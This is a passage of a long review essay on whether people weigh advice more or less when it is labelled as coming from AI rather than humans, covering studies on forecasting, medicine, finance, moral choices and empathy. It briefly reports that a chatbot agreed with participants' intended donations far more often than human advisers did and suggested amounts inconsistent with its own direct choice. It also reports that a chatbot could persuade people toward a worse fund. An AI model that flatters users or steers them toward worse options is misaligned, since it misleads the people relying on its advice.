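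The professionals' loss of accuracy is less certain than their reluctance to take the advice, because it rests on only three events, and the advice on one of them was poor. The tournament forecast gave the sanctions a 12% chance, but they happened two days before the deadline, so the forecast had a Brier score of 1.55. Adopting the advice on all three questions would have produced an average score of 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time. Whether people gained by taking the advice therefore depended heavily on how bad their first forecasts were, and a different set of events might have favoured the professionals.

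### ChatGPT and fellow students

The algorithm in these experiments was a simple average. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, used a language model instead. In 2023 and 2024, 87 students in a laboratory at the University of Osaka read 30 short news articles in Japanese. People had written ten of them, GPT-2 (an early language model from OpenAI) had written ten, and the rest began with human text and continued with GPT-2's. Students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw an estimate offered as advice, and then answered again. For 45 students the advice came from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and the other 42 saw the first answer of another student in the same session.

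The average weight of advice was 0.592 for ChatGPT and 0.326 for fellow students. This gap is much wider than the ones Logg and colleagues found, but the two groups saw different advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

ChatGPT's advice was hardly better on average than the students'. Its estimates scored 0.721 and theirs scored 0.719, on a scale where 1 is perfect and answering "50%" every time would score 0.603. Better advice is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, especially as nobody learned the right answers along the way. However, two advisers with similar average scores can still differ in the individual advice they give. One may stay closer to what participants already think, for example, or give more extreme answers, and either could affect how far people change their answers.

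Students improved by 3.1 percentage points after seeing ChatGPT's advice and by 1.4 points after seeing another student's. Fu and Hanaki attribute this mainly to the higher quality of ChatGPT's advice, but that is hard to accept because the average difference in quality was 0.2 points. They also found that good advice helped more when it came from ChatGPT, and that poor advice was less likely to help when it came from ChatGPT than from a student. Both results would follow if people moved further towards ChatGPT's answers than towards students' answers, whatever their quality. If so, the source mostly affected how much weight people gave the advice, and the quality of the advice determined whether the extra weight helped them.

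For a revised version of the paper, Fu and Hanaki ran more sessions in 2025 with 133 other students. Participants gave advice from students in earlier sessions a weight of 0.322, practically the same as before, so having the advisers in the same room had not made participants rely on them less. They gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.505 and academic linguists' advice 0.551. The linguists' advice was a little worse than ChatGPT's, with an average score of 0.692, but participants could not have known this. Rieger and colleagues found the same order for trust, with the machine above an untrained person and below a specialist.

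The effect of labelling an adviser as AI is even harder to separate from the effect of the advice itself when the adviser can argue. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, but it could also persuade people to choose the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had significantly less influence. The chatbot may have argued more skilfully, in which case it might have had more influence even if people had believed it was human.

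### Language models and identical advice

People often give the same advice no more weight when they are told it comes from a language model instead of a person. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students advice from a GPT model on multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects. Some students read that the advice came from an "AI chatbot", and others that it came from a human "expert". Across 2,828 answers, the label had no significant effect on how much weight they gave the advice. In the 2026 forecasting experiment, the results for a personal AI and a human expert were also nearly equal.

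In both cases the human was an expert. People who give a chatbot as much weight as an expert may still give it more than they would give an ordinary person, so these results don't contradict algorithm appreciation. But they do count against the idea that people give an AI extra weight no matter who it is compared with.

Two comparisons with ordinary people are harder to reconcile with it. In the thesis *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), participants played an online game about trusting others, with advice from ChatGPT in half the trials and from another participant in the other half. The source made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice, with or without time pressure. This experiment recorded only whether people took the advice, which is a coarser measure than how far their answers moved toward it. Deciding whether to trust another player is also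 a social judgement, and people may think calculation is less useful for that than for estimating a percentage.

For the other comparison, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on how people learn from AI recommendations, includes a new plot of older data from an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues. All the advice in that experiment came from the same pool of human answers, and people revised their beliefs in much the same way whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Fu and Hanaki, however, cite the same experiment as evidence that people are more likely to respond to advice labelled as AI. Both could be right if the AI label makes a few more people respond but hardly changes the average revision.

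### Preferring a source and using it

People's stated preferences for human or algorithmic advice are a poor guide to how much the advice persuades them. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events. Participants preferred human advice about politics and an algorithm's advice about economics. In the second study, they liked a combination of the two best, whatever the subject. But none of these preferences affected how persuasive they found the advice.

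The weight participants gave the advice depended on how it compared with their own forecast, including how far apart the two were and how confident the adviser was relative to the participant. This makes sense because people stating a preference are thinking about types of adviser in general, while people revising a forecast have two particular numbers to reconcile. Someone who has forecast 60% can accept advice of 65% from almost anyone, but would be puzzled by advice of 5% from any source.

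Another possible explanation is that people compare advisers side by side when they state a preference, but usually see only one when they revise an estimate. Logg and colleagues tested this with the photograph by letting 52 people choose whose advice to see. Thirty-nine chose the algorithm over another participant, consistent with how much weight other people gave each source. So comparing advisers side by side is not enough to turn people against an algorithm.

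People's preference for a human or an algorithm can also depend on things that hardly matter once they have the advice. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, asked 211 British adults to imagine investing part of their income with the help of either a human expert or an algorithm. Each option promised a return of 3% or 21%, and either gave advice or made the decision itself. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, too close to the midpoint to count as a preference for either. Across three experiments on investing and dating, people cared about the benefits and about how much control they would keep. In a weight-of-advice experiment, participants always make the final decision, so fear of losing control gives them little reason to reject the advice.

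People may also like an adviser because it agrees with them. In the £97 lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants named a provisional donation before they chatted, and this amount strongly predicted their final donation. The AI endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser can earn high ratings this way without changing anyone's mind. When the researchers put the decision to ChatGPT directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the sums it suggested in conversation averaged less than £37.

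Beliefs about a source sometimes predict its use. Fu and Hanaki asked their students whether AI or humans would be more accurate at judging the articles, and students gave more weight to advice from the source they had named. Using ChatGPT often in daily life made no such difference. The result about beliefs conflicts with Himmelstein and Budescu's, possibly because Fu and Hanaki asked about accuracy in the task itself rather than in a whole field such as politics. Cost also affected use in *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation*, where people who had to pay for advice asked for it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask.

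### Small prizes and no feedback

Most of the evidence for algorithm appreciation comes from people who were given a number as advice, had little to lose and couldn't find out whether the advice was good. In the photograph experiment, an accurate answer earned a place in a raffle for $10. In Osaka, an error of 10 percentage points cost a student at most 30 yen of a possible 2,300 yen bonus, and no one saw any results until all 30 articles were done. Under these conditions, the label can affect how far people move their answers toward the advice, at least when the alternative is advice from an ordinary person. The same may not be true of a patient choosing a treatment, or of someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year.

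People who use an advisor repeatedly can judge it by its record, but whether it is labelled as AI or human may affect how they interpret that record. Most research in this area has looked at one-off decisions, according to *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, a preprint reporting five studies with 1,351 people. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they believed it belonged to the human.

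## For which tasks and people does the preference change?

People tend to prefer an AI to a person when they think the AI is more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this rule with a meta-analysis of 442 comparisons of AI and humans, drawn from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured the AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and favoured the human, by a wider margin, when either one failed (d = −0.50).

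Cohen's d, written d, is the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary. If people rate helpers from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a d of 0.27 means the AI's average rating is about 5 points higher than the human's, and a d of −0.50 means it is 10 points lower.

Suppose we pick at random one person who rated an AI and one who rated a human. If people had no preference, the AI would get the higher rating half the time. Assuming that both sets of ratings follow a bell curve of the same width, it would do so about 58% of the time with a d of 0.27 and about 36% of the time with a d of −0.50. Many individuals therefore go against the average in both situations.

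The studies cover much more than advice. Qin and colleagues included the soldier experiments and *Algorithm appreciation*, as well as research on robots in restaurants, news articles written by software, automated job interviews and self-driving cars. The newest papers on their list are from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the averages describe how people responded to older systems.

### How the researchers sorted the studies

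The comparisons came from 93 "decision contexts", such as cancer diagnosis. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated how capable people would think AI was in each study's context and how much the task called for personal treatment. Qin and colleagues then used the ratings to sort the results into four groups. These are the average values of d after they removed eight outliers:

| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
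|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The claim is weaker because the coders, who had not taken part in the experiments, rated the contexts after the results were in. A coder who has heard that patients dislike machine diagnosis may rate diagnosis as a personal matter for that reason, and the rating would then partly repeat the result it is supposed to explain. Perceived capability is also close to preference, since people would need a special reason to prefer a helper they thought was worse. The contexts also differ in other ways, such as how much is at stake, which could produce the same pattern.

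The pattern does hold up in several checks, however. Qin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the median ratings as the dividing lines, and again with only the studies that scored at or above the median for quality. Both times, people favoured the AI in the same group and the human in the other three. Thirteen coders also rated how analytical and how emotional each context was. People did not prefer the AI in analytical, unemotional contexts (d = −0.17), and no other combination that included these ratings reliably predicted a preference for AI. This suggests that hindsight alone is not enough to produce a neat rule, since "analytical and unemotional" matches the popular idea of what machines are good at and should have worked well.

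The rule also predicts the average result across studies better than it predicts the result of any one study. Qin and colleagues estimated that in contexts that meet both conditions, the true effect in 80% of studies would lie between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies would find a preference for people even there. The preference for AI was also stronger for physical robots than for software, and stronger when each participant saw only one kind of helper.

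### A route

Finding a route is the easiest case for the rule. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments, with more than 56,000 participants, which found that people trust algorithms more for objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than for subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. People saw giving directions as very objective and thought algorithms did it better than human experts. A route doesn't usually need to suit the traveller's personality either, so both conditions hold. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps instead of more traditional ways to navigate.

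Drivers sometimes overrule the navigation app. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, suggest that some expect their own experience to get them there faster, and that others like to navigate for themselves. These drivers are not exceptions to the rule, because they are relying on themselves rather than on another person.

In one experiment, Castelo and colleagues found that people preferred human advice more strongly for dating than for finance. They measured how often people clicked on advertisements for each kind of advice. For financial advice, 1.6% clicked when the advice came from an algorithm and 1.8% when it came from a person. For dating advice, the figures were 0.5% and 2.1%.

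People's reliance on an algorithm depends on how they think about a task as well as on the task itself. Castelo and colleagues asked participants to predict the future value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that prices are driven by feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm measured 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. When participants had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, the gap almost disappeared (0.40 and 0.36).

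This experiment supports the capability half of the rule more directly than the coders' ratings do, because the researchers changed the description themselves. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019), the journal article behind the summary, reports the same effect more generally, with people trusting and using an algorithm more when a task seems more objective. But the experiment provides little evidence about the need for personal treatment, since a stock index is impersonal under either description.

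Whether people prefer a product recommendation from AI or from another person can also depend on what they want from the product. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020) describes research by Longoni and Cian with over 3,000 participants. People were more open to an AI's recommendation when they cared about a product's practical qualities, and more resistant when they cared about the experience of using it. Someone buying a coat for a polar expedition might therefore be more open to an AI's recommendation than someone buying one for a party.

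### A diagnosis

A medical diagnosis seems to fail the second condition, because patients want someone to consider their particular case. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use healthcare provided by an AI than by a human. They attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant to use AI.

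The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were considering care for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. These experiments are stronger evidence for the second condition than the meta-analysis is, because the researchers varied only how personal the care was. The result about other people's care may also help explain why the physicians described earlier, who were assessing other people's X-rays, rated advice more highly when it was labelled as coming from AI.

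Researchers have disagreed about how strong patients' reluctance is. In three of the experiments, participants compared a human provider with either an AI or a second human for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or implanting a pacemaker. They rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that when participants read that the AI performed better than the human, their average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, meaning that on average they preferred the AI.

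In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI, only that participants favoured a superior AI less strongly than they favoured a superior human. In another of their experiments, people chose between providers that differed in type (human or AI), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The researchers interpreted the results as showing that provider type mattered most, with accuracy a close second and price a distant third.

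The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Patients see being a machine as a drawback, but enough extra accuracy can outweigh it. This conflicts with a strict reading of Qin and colleagues' rule, under which people who want personal treatment should prefer the human however capable the machine is. The difference may arise because the coders judged AI's general reputation in each context, whereas these participants saw both providers' success rates.

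### A moral choice

People are even more reluctant to accept AI when a task involves moral judgement. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 effects from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. With other study features held equal, acceptance of AI was 0.20 standard deviations lower for tasks involving moral judgement, such as hiring and court decisions, and 0.23 lower for tasks involving sensitive personal information.

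Part of the reason fits the rule. People doubt that machines can make moral judgements because they think this requires emotion and empathy, which they see machines as lacking. But Li and colleagues also describe a finding by Dietvorst and Bartels that doesn't fit the rule: people object to algorithms making moral trade-offs because they believe algorithms consider only consequences. Many people think some acts are wrong whatever their results, so someone might object to a machine precisely because they expect it to calculate the consequences perfectly. Making the machine more capable or its treatment more personal would not answer this objection.

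Jackson Lu, a co-author of the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that the rule's two dimensions capture much of what shapes people's preferences. Lu adds that the researchers do not claim these are the only dimensions that matter.

The preference also depends on whether the AI makes the moral choice or only advises on it. Li and colleagues found that, across all kinds of task, acceptance was 0.34 lower for systems that carried out decisions than for systems that advised. The Wharton study of ethical advice and the £97 lottery experiment, described earlier, suggest that people can prefer human judgement in moral matters and still value an AI's advice about them.

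### Accepting a no but not a yes

The same expert may follow one piece of an AI's advice and discount the next, depending on what it recommends. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* describes four studies of experts who evaluated investments with AI advice: two randomised experiments, a field study and a set of interviews. The AI's advice significantly influenced the experts' evaluations when it was against investing, but had no significant effect when it was in favour.

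The experts' beliefs about what an AI can know explain the difference. They judged investments partly on explicit knowledge, which someone can write down as facts and criteria, and partly on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. They trusted the AI with explicit knowledge but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge. Failing the explicit criteria is enough to make an investment bad, so an AI that understands only those criteria can be right to reject it. But a good investment also has to pass on tacit grounds, which the experts thought the AI couldn't check. So when it recommended investing, they examined the tacit side themselves and often ended up disagreeing with it.

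The experts reasoned soundly given what they believed about the AI's abilities. If those beliefs were wrong, though, the experts relied too little on half of its advice. And if an AI's advice can turn a yes into a no but rarely the reverse, a firm will probably make fewer investments than if its experts had worked alone.

The researchers did not find the same asymmetry when the advice came from a human. This suggests that fear of losing money does not explain it alone, since that fear would presumably make a warning weigh more than encouragement from any source.

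Experienced staff in other fields also think they know things that an algorithm doesn't account for. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a study of corporate IT support workers, who resisted an algorithm's recommendations when they foresaw wider problems for the organisation's systems. Longer-serving employees believed that their experience let them consider more factors. Similar confidence may partly explain why the national security professionals described earlier took so little advice from any source.

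### Judging advice and acting on it

People's opinions of advice can differ from their willingness to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that distinguishes studies where participants only evaluate what an AI or a human has produced from studies where they must decide whether to accept a recommendation. Participants who only evaluated showed no significant preference for either source, but those making decisions generally preferred human advice. For example, people rate a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a human, but are more likely to adopt the human's plan.

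The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance. Longoni and colleagues found something similar when people considered healthcare for someone else. In that case, people can judge the care without worrying about whether it suits their own body.

In the working paper *A Simple Explanation Reconciles "Algorithm Aversion" and "Algorithm Appreciation"*, Logg and Schlund (2024) propose instead that people show aversion when they answer hypothetical questions and appreciation when they make real judgements. Discussing the paper, Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of an official choosing how to screen travellers for security risks. The official might say in a survey that they prefer human judgement but still use an accurate algorithm at work.

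Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues found a similar gap in three survey experiments with police and legal professionals, who expressed scepticism about algorithms but were willing to use them in their decisions.

The two accounts can both be right, even though having to decide makes people favour humans in one and algorithms in the other, because they compare different things. The meta-analysis compares evaluating advice with deciding whether to take it, and that decision can be imaginary. Logg and Schlund compare hypothetical decisions with real ones. A participant who reads "Would you follow this treatment plan?" is therefore making a decision by the meta-analysis's definition, but only a hypothetical one by Logg and Schlund's. People could favour humans when they imagine a decision and lose some of that preference when they have to make one.

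Li and colleagues found signs of both patterns in one dataset. With other features held equal, acceptance of AI was 0.27 lower when researchers measured behaviour than when they measured attitudes. It was also 0.36 higher when participants could earn something extra for doing well, which gave them a reason to care about accuracy. Li and colleagues counted intentions as well as actions as behaviour, and they classed only 7 of the 287 effects as coming from real-world settings. Most of the "behaviour" in this literature is therefore what people did, or said they would do, in response to an invented scenario.

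The first of these differences is less certain than the second, because the averages for attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17) did not differ significantly until Li and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies.

So both accounts can be true, but hypothetical questions can't explain all of the aversion. Longoni and colleagues found that people were reluctant to use medical AI in real choices as well as imagined ones. The people who avoided the algorithm's dating advertisements were also making a real choice, although a click is only a small commitment.

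Logg and Schlund's explanation is harder to assess because real and hypothetical judgements often involve different tasks. Experiments with real judgements usually need a correct answer so that researchers can pay people for accuracy, so they often ask people to estimate numbers. Hypothetical questions often concern medicine, hiring or the courts, where it would be unethical to let an experiment decide the outcome. People may therefore prefer algorithms in real judgements partly because the tasks are impersonal and calculable. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to present the same task as both a real and a hypothetical judgement.

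### Differences between people and countries

Age and gender seem to make little difference. Li and colleagues found that neither the average age of a study's participants nor the share of women predicted acceptance of AI, and that student samples didn't differ from others. However, these comparisons are between whole samples, so they could miss differences between individuals.

Preferences seem to differ between countries, but the evidence is inconsistent. Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis found a stronger preference for AI in countries with low unemployment, and a stronger preference for humans in countries where more people have higher education and use the internet. Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI was 0.19 higher in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom than elsewhere. Education and internet use are high in all three, so Qin and colleagues' results would lead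 one to expect lower acceptance there. The two teams collected different studies and adjusted for different variables, and a few countries can differ from the rest in many ways that neither team measured.

Lu suggests in the MIT article that people who worry about losing their jobs to AI are less likely to embrace it, which would explain the result for unemployment. This is plausible, but national unemployment rates can't show whether the people who fear for their jobs are the ones who prefer humans.

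Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm as the decision-maker in the same ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human.

In the same year, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) reported in *In Praise of Computation* that people split about evenly when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the results probably differ less because of their general approach than because of whom they asked and what they asked about. People could strongly prefer humans in serious matters and still split evenly over a wider range of choices. But both papers rely on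 hypothetical choices, which, if Logg and Schlund are right, overstate how often people would turn an algorithm down.

### Change over time

People are only slightly reluctant to accept AI on average, and their reluctance seems to be shrinking. Across all their studies, Li and colleagues found an average effect of −0.15, where negative values favour humans. If one person rated an AI and another rated a human, the human would get the higher rating about 54% of the time. Individual effects ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, so some preferences for humans, and some for AI, were much stronger than the average.

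Acceptance rose by 0.02 a year with other features held equal. Over ten years this would add up to 0.20, which is more than the average reluctance. But Li and colleagues compared papers published in different years and did not follow the same people over time. The systems also improved during those years, so people may have become more open to AI in general, or they may have responded as before to better systems.

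Some older findings about particular tasks may no longer hold. Participants in Castelo and colleagues' research thought predicting how funny a joke is, choosing a gift and recommending a partner were among the least suitable tasks for an algorithm. Sunstein and Gaffe consider it an open question whether people would still think so. By 2024, researchers had shown that algorithms with suitable data could be better than people at predicting how funny a given person would find a joke, and many people were using dating apps that chose potential partners for them.

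The four groups in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis suggest that preferences won't shift equally for every task as AI becomes more capable. Where personal treatment was unnecessary, the average was −0.47 when people saw AI as less capable and 0.27 when they saw it as more capable. Where personal treatment was necessary, the averages were −0.36 and −0.43, so greater perceived capability brought no gain. If the same pattern holds over time, people will come to prefer AI for more impersonal tasks as it improves, but will still want a human for therapy or a job interview. This forecast is tentative because the groups contain different tasks, and only 14 samples combined an AI seen as more capable with a need for personal treatment.

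A change in how personal AI seems might matter more for those tasks. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.28 higher for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT than for specialised ones, although only 37 of the effects involved general-purpose systems. In the medical experiments, telling people that an AI's care was personalised removed their reluctance. A language model that asks patients about their circumstances and adjusts its answers might reduce that reluctance even if nobody describes it as personalised.

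## Do people respond to the AI's words or to its name?

People who get help from an AI may respond to the wording of the reply or to the knowledge that an AI wrote it. Ordinary comparisons, such as the £97 lottery experiment, don't separate these effects. Experiments that put different labels on identical advice measure the effect of the name, but not the effect of anything distinctive about how AI systems write.

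A crossed design separates the effect of the AI's words from the effect of its name. Researchers collect texts by people and by a language model, and show each kind half the time under a "human" label and half the time under an "AI" label, so half the labels are false. They measure the effect of the words by comparing responses to the two kinds of text under the same label, and the effect of the name by comparing responses to the same kind of text under different labels.

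### Health answers under true and false labels

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this design for health information. They took 75 questions that certified health professionals had answered, such as what to do for burns, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write answers of similar length. Participants read answers labelled "Human Professionals" or "Artificial Intelligence" and rated each on 13 statements, for example that the information appeared objective. The trust score was the average of these ratings, from 1 to 5. The researchers did not tell participants that a label might be wrong.

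They ran the experiment twice, with 40 people in a laboratory and 142 people online:

| Author of the text | Laboratory, "human" label | Laboratory, "AI" label | Online, "human" label | Online, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3.92 | 3.78 | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Health professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 | 4.01 | 3.76 |

In the laboratory, participants trusted the model's text more than the professionals' text, by 0.25 points when both were labelled "human" and by 0.22 when both were labelled "AI". They trusted text labelled "AI" less than text labelled "human", by 0.14 points when the model had written it and by 0.11 when professionals had. The label made about the same difference for both kinds of text, so the effects of author and label add together. Participants most trusted the model's text falsely labelled "human", and least trusted the professionals' text falsely labelled "AI".

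In the online experiment, the label affected trust more than the text did. The AI label lowered trust by 0.20 to 0.25 points, while text written by the model raised it by only 0.06 to 0.11. The results of the two experiments may differ because only the laboratory participants could compare text by both kinds of author. Participants in both experiments saw both labels, but online each person read answers written either by the model or by professionals, so no one could notice that one kind was better written.

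Outside experiments, labels are usually true, so the most practical comparison is between the model's text labelled "AI" and the professionals' text labelled "human". The model's text scored slightly higher in the laboratory (3.78 to 3.67) and slightly lower online (3.87 to 4.01). The study doesn't show whether people trust openly labelled AI health information more or less than a professional's.

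Participants' online comments suggest that the words and the name affect trust for different reasons. Participants described AI answers as simpler, better structured and easier to understand. Their reasons for trusting professionals included medical training, experience with real cases, and a moral and professional duty not to misinform. These reasons concern the person, and readers can't see most of them in the text of an answer.

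The scores also don't measure accuracy. Two researchers checked GPT-4's answers against the professionals' and kept only the ones they both approved, so participants never saw a well-written answer that was wrong. More than 90% of participants were under 35, and older people might respond differently to either label.

### The same financial advice in three styles

Two authors who answer the same question may include different facts, so even a crossed design doesn't show whether readers prefer one author's style or content. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* avoids this problem by using three versions of each piece of advice that differ only in style. ChatGPT wrote the AI version, and the researchers rewrote it by hand, once in the style of a financial planner and once in the style of a forum member, so the "expert" advice didn't come from an expert. The 285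 American participants each rated four pieces of advice on ten qualities, including readability, risk of financial harm and whether they would feel comfortable following the advice.

Participants rated the expert style more favourably than the AI style on nine of the ten qualities (d = 0.20 to 0.47). The two styles didn't differ significantly on the tenth, how well the advice acknowledged risks. Participants who saw no labels, and so could only have been responding to the writing, still rated the expert style more favourably on eight qualities.

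The effect of the labels is less clear. Participants who saw the AI-style advice under a false label rated it as better suited to the situation and higher in overall quality than those who saw it with no label (d = 0.42 for each). But a correct AI label raised the rating for suitability almost as much (d = 0.40). It also raised the rating for quality (d = 0.31), although that increase could be due to chance. Most of the gain may therefore have come from having a label at all, or from differences between the groups of participants, rather than from hiding the AI's name.

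*Trustworthy FinAInce* reports on the same participants, so it is not a replication. The number of people, their average age, their incomes and their answers about AI use are identical in the two papers. It does add an analysis of each label's effect. Readers judged the source to be 0.23 standard deviations more knowledgeable when it had an expert label than when it had no label. The AI label did not significantly change how they judged the message, its safety or its source. The paper also found no evidence that the effect of the style depended on the label, which agrees with the health experiment.

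At the end, participants ranked all three versions of some new advice, shown side by side. Of these participants, 47.4% ranked the expert style first, 29.1% the forum style and 23.5% the AI style. When asked what had influenced their ranking, 65.6% chose clear reasoning and only 7.0% chose the displayed source. These answers are plausible because the ranking was similar among participants who saw no label, though people aren't always aware of what influences them.

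Readers preferred the AI's text in the health experiment but the expert style in this one. The most likely explanation is that AI systems don't have one fixed way of writing. Participants in the health experiment found the AI's answers easy to read. The financial researchers made their AI style impersonal and full of if–then reasoning, and readers found it the least readable of the three styles. Readability can't be the whole explanation, because the forum style was at least as easy to read as the expert style, yet people trusted it no more than the AI style. A developer could remove much of the AI style's disadvantage without changing the advice, because a chatbot can write like a financial planner when asked.

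### Bad arguments under a human name

In *Label Over Logic?*, the source label affected how well people recognised bad reasoning. In the experiment, 505 American participants each judged 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as the argument that people should stick to the tradition of fearing snakes because that fear had saved many lives in Nepal. People had written all the comments with some help from AI, but each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no label at all. They rated how logical each comment was, and afterwards how much they trusted the commenter, on scales from 1 to 5.

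| Label | How logical the faulty comments seemed | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Participants found faulty arguments much more logical when they thought a person had written them or was mainly responsible for them. The label made no difference to how they rated sound arguments. The human label therefore made participants worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, whereas general goodwill towards people would have raised every rating equally. Participants who saw the human label were no less confident in their ratings than those who saw the other labels. The label hardly changed the ratings that three language models gave the same arguments.

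The two mixed labels had very different effects, although both mention a human and an AI. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by an AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas refined by a person. They seem to have cared more about who came up with the ideas than who worked on the wording.

Ratings under the AI label were close to those with no label, while ratings under the human label were much higher. The human label apparently raised readers' trust more than the AI label lowered it. Every answer in the health experiment had a label, so the gap between its labels might reflect distrust of AI, extra trust in professionals, or both.

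Readers who feel reassured may read less carefully. Participants who saw the label "human" or "human with AI assistance" finished about three minutes sooner on average than the others, who took about 28 minutes. Eye tracking in the laboratory health experiment provides weaker evidence. Participants' eyes rested on the text more often when the label was "AI" in a direct comparison of the labels, but the main statistical analysis found no overall effect of the label on this measure.

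### Medical advice and empathy

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments, with 2,280 people in total, that measured how correct and how caring people found medical advice. Participants read four short online exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but the label attributed them to a doctor, to an AI, or to the two together.

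Participants rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI. In the first experiment, answers labelled as coming from AI scored 0.28 standard deviations lower for reliability and 0.27 lower for empathy than those labelled as coming from a doctor. The second experiment, which used a sample representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, found the same pattern. Participants in it were also less willing to follow the advice when the label mentioned AI. However, the label didn't affect how easy they found the answers to understand, which, unlike reliability and empathy, they could judge from the text without trusting the author.

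Advice attributed to both an AI and a doctor scored no higher than advice attributed to the AI alone, whereas the label "human with AI assistance" worked almost as well as "human" for the faulty arguments. The wording may explain the difference. In their second experiment, Reis and colleagues put the AI first, describing the joint source as a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised and supplemented. That description was roughly true, since ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had checked them, but participants rated the advice lower under it than under the inaccurate label that credited only a doctor.

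The name might matter even more when someone wants comfort rather than information. A reply to someone whose father has just died can't really be correct or incorrect, and its value may depend on whether anyone meant it. This would fit the earlier finding that people prefer humans when they want personal treatment.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested the effects of the words and the name separately. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply from an AI or from a person. Labroots (2024) reports that some of the replies were falsely labelled. Participants felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, a later study that summarises the results, says that people felt equally heard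 by AI and human replies when the labels were accurate, so the harm from the AI label roughly cancelled the benefit of the AI's writing.

Rubin and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025, as described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). An AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them more empathetic when the label named a human author. The more participants suspected that an AI had edited a reply labeled as human, the less empathetic they found it. Their ratings therefore depended on what they believed about the author, which the label only partly controlled. People who write their own messages may lose some of the credit if the recipient suspects that they had help.

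The AI label doesn't always cancel the advantage of the AI's text. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people who read replies to someone else's situation found the AI's replies more compassionate even when they knew who had written each one. The human writers included trained crisis responders. However, the readers didn't need compassion themselves.

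### Choosing a person and preferring the AI's reply

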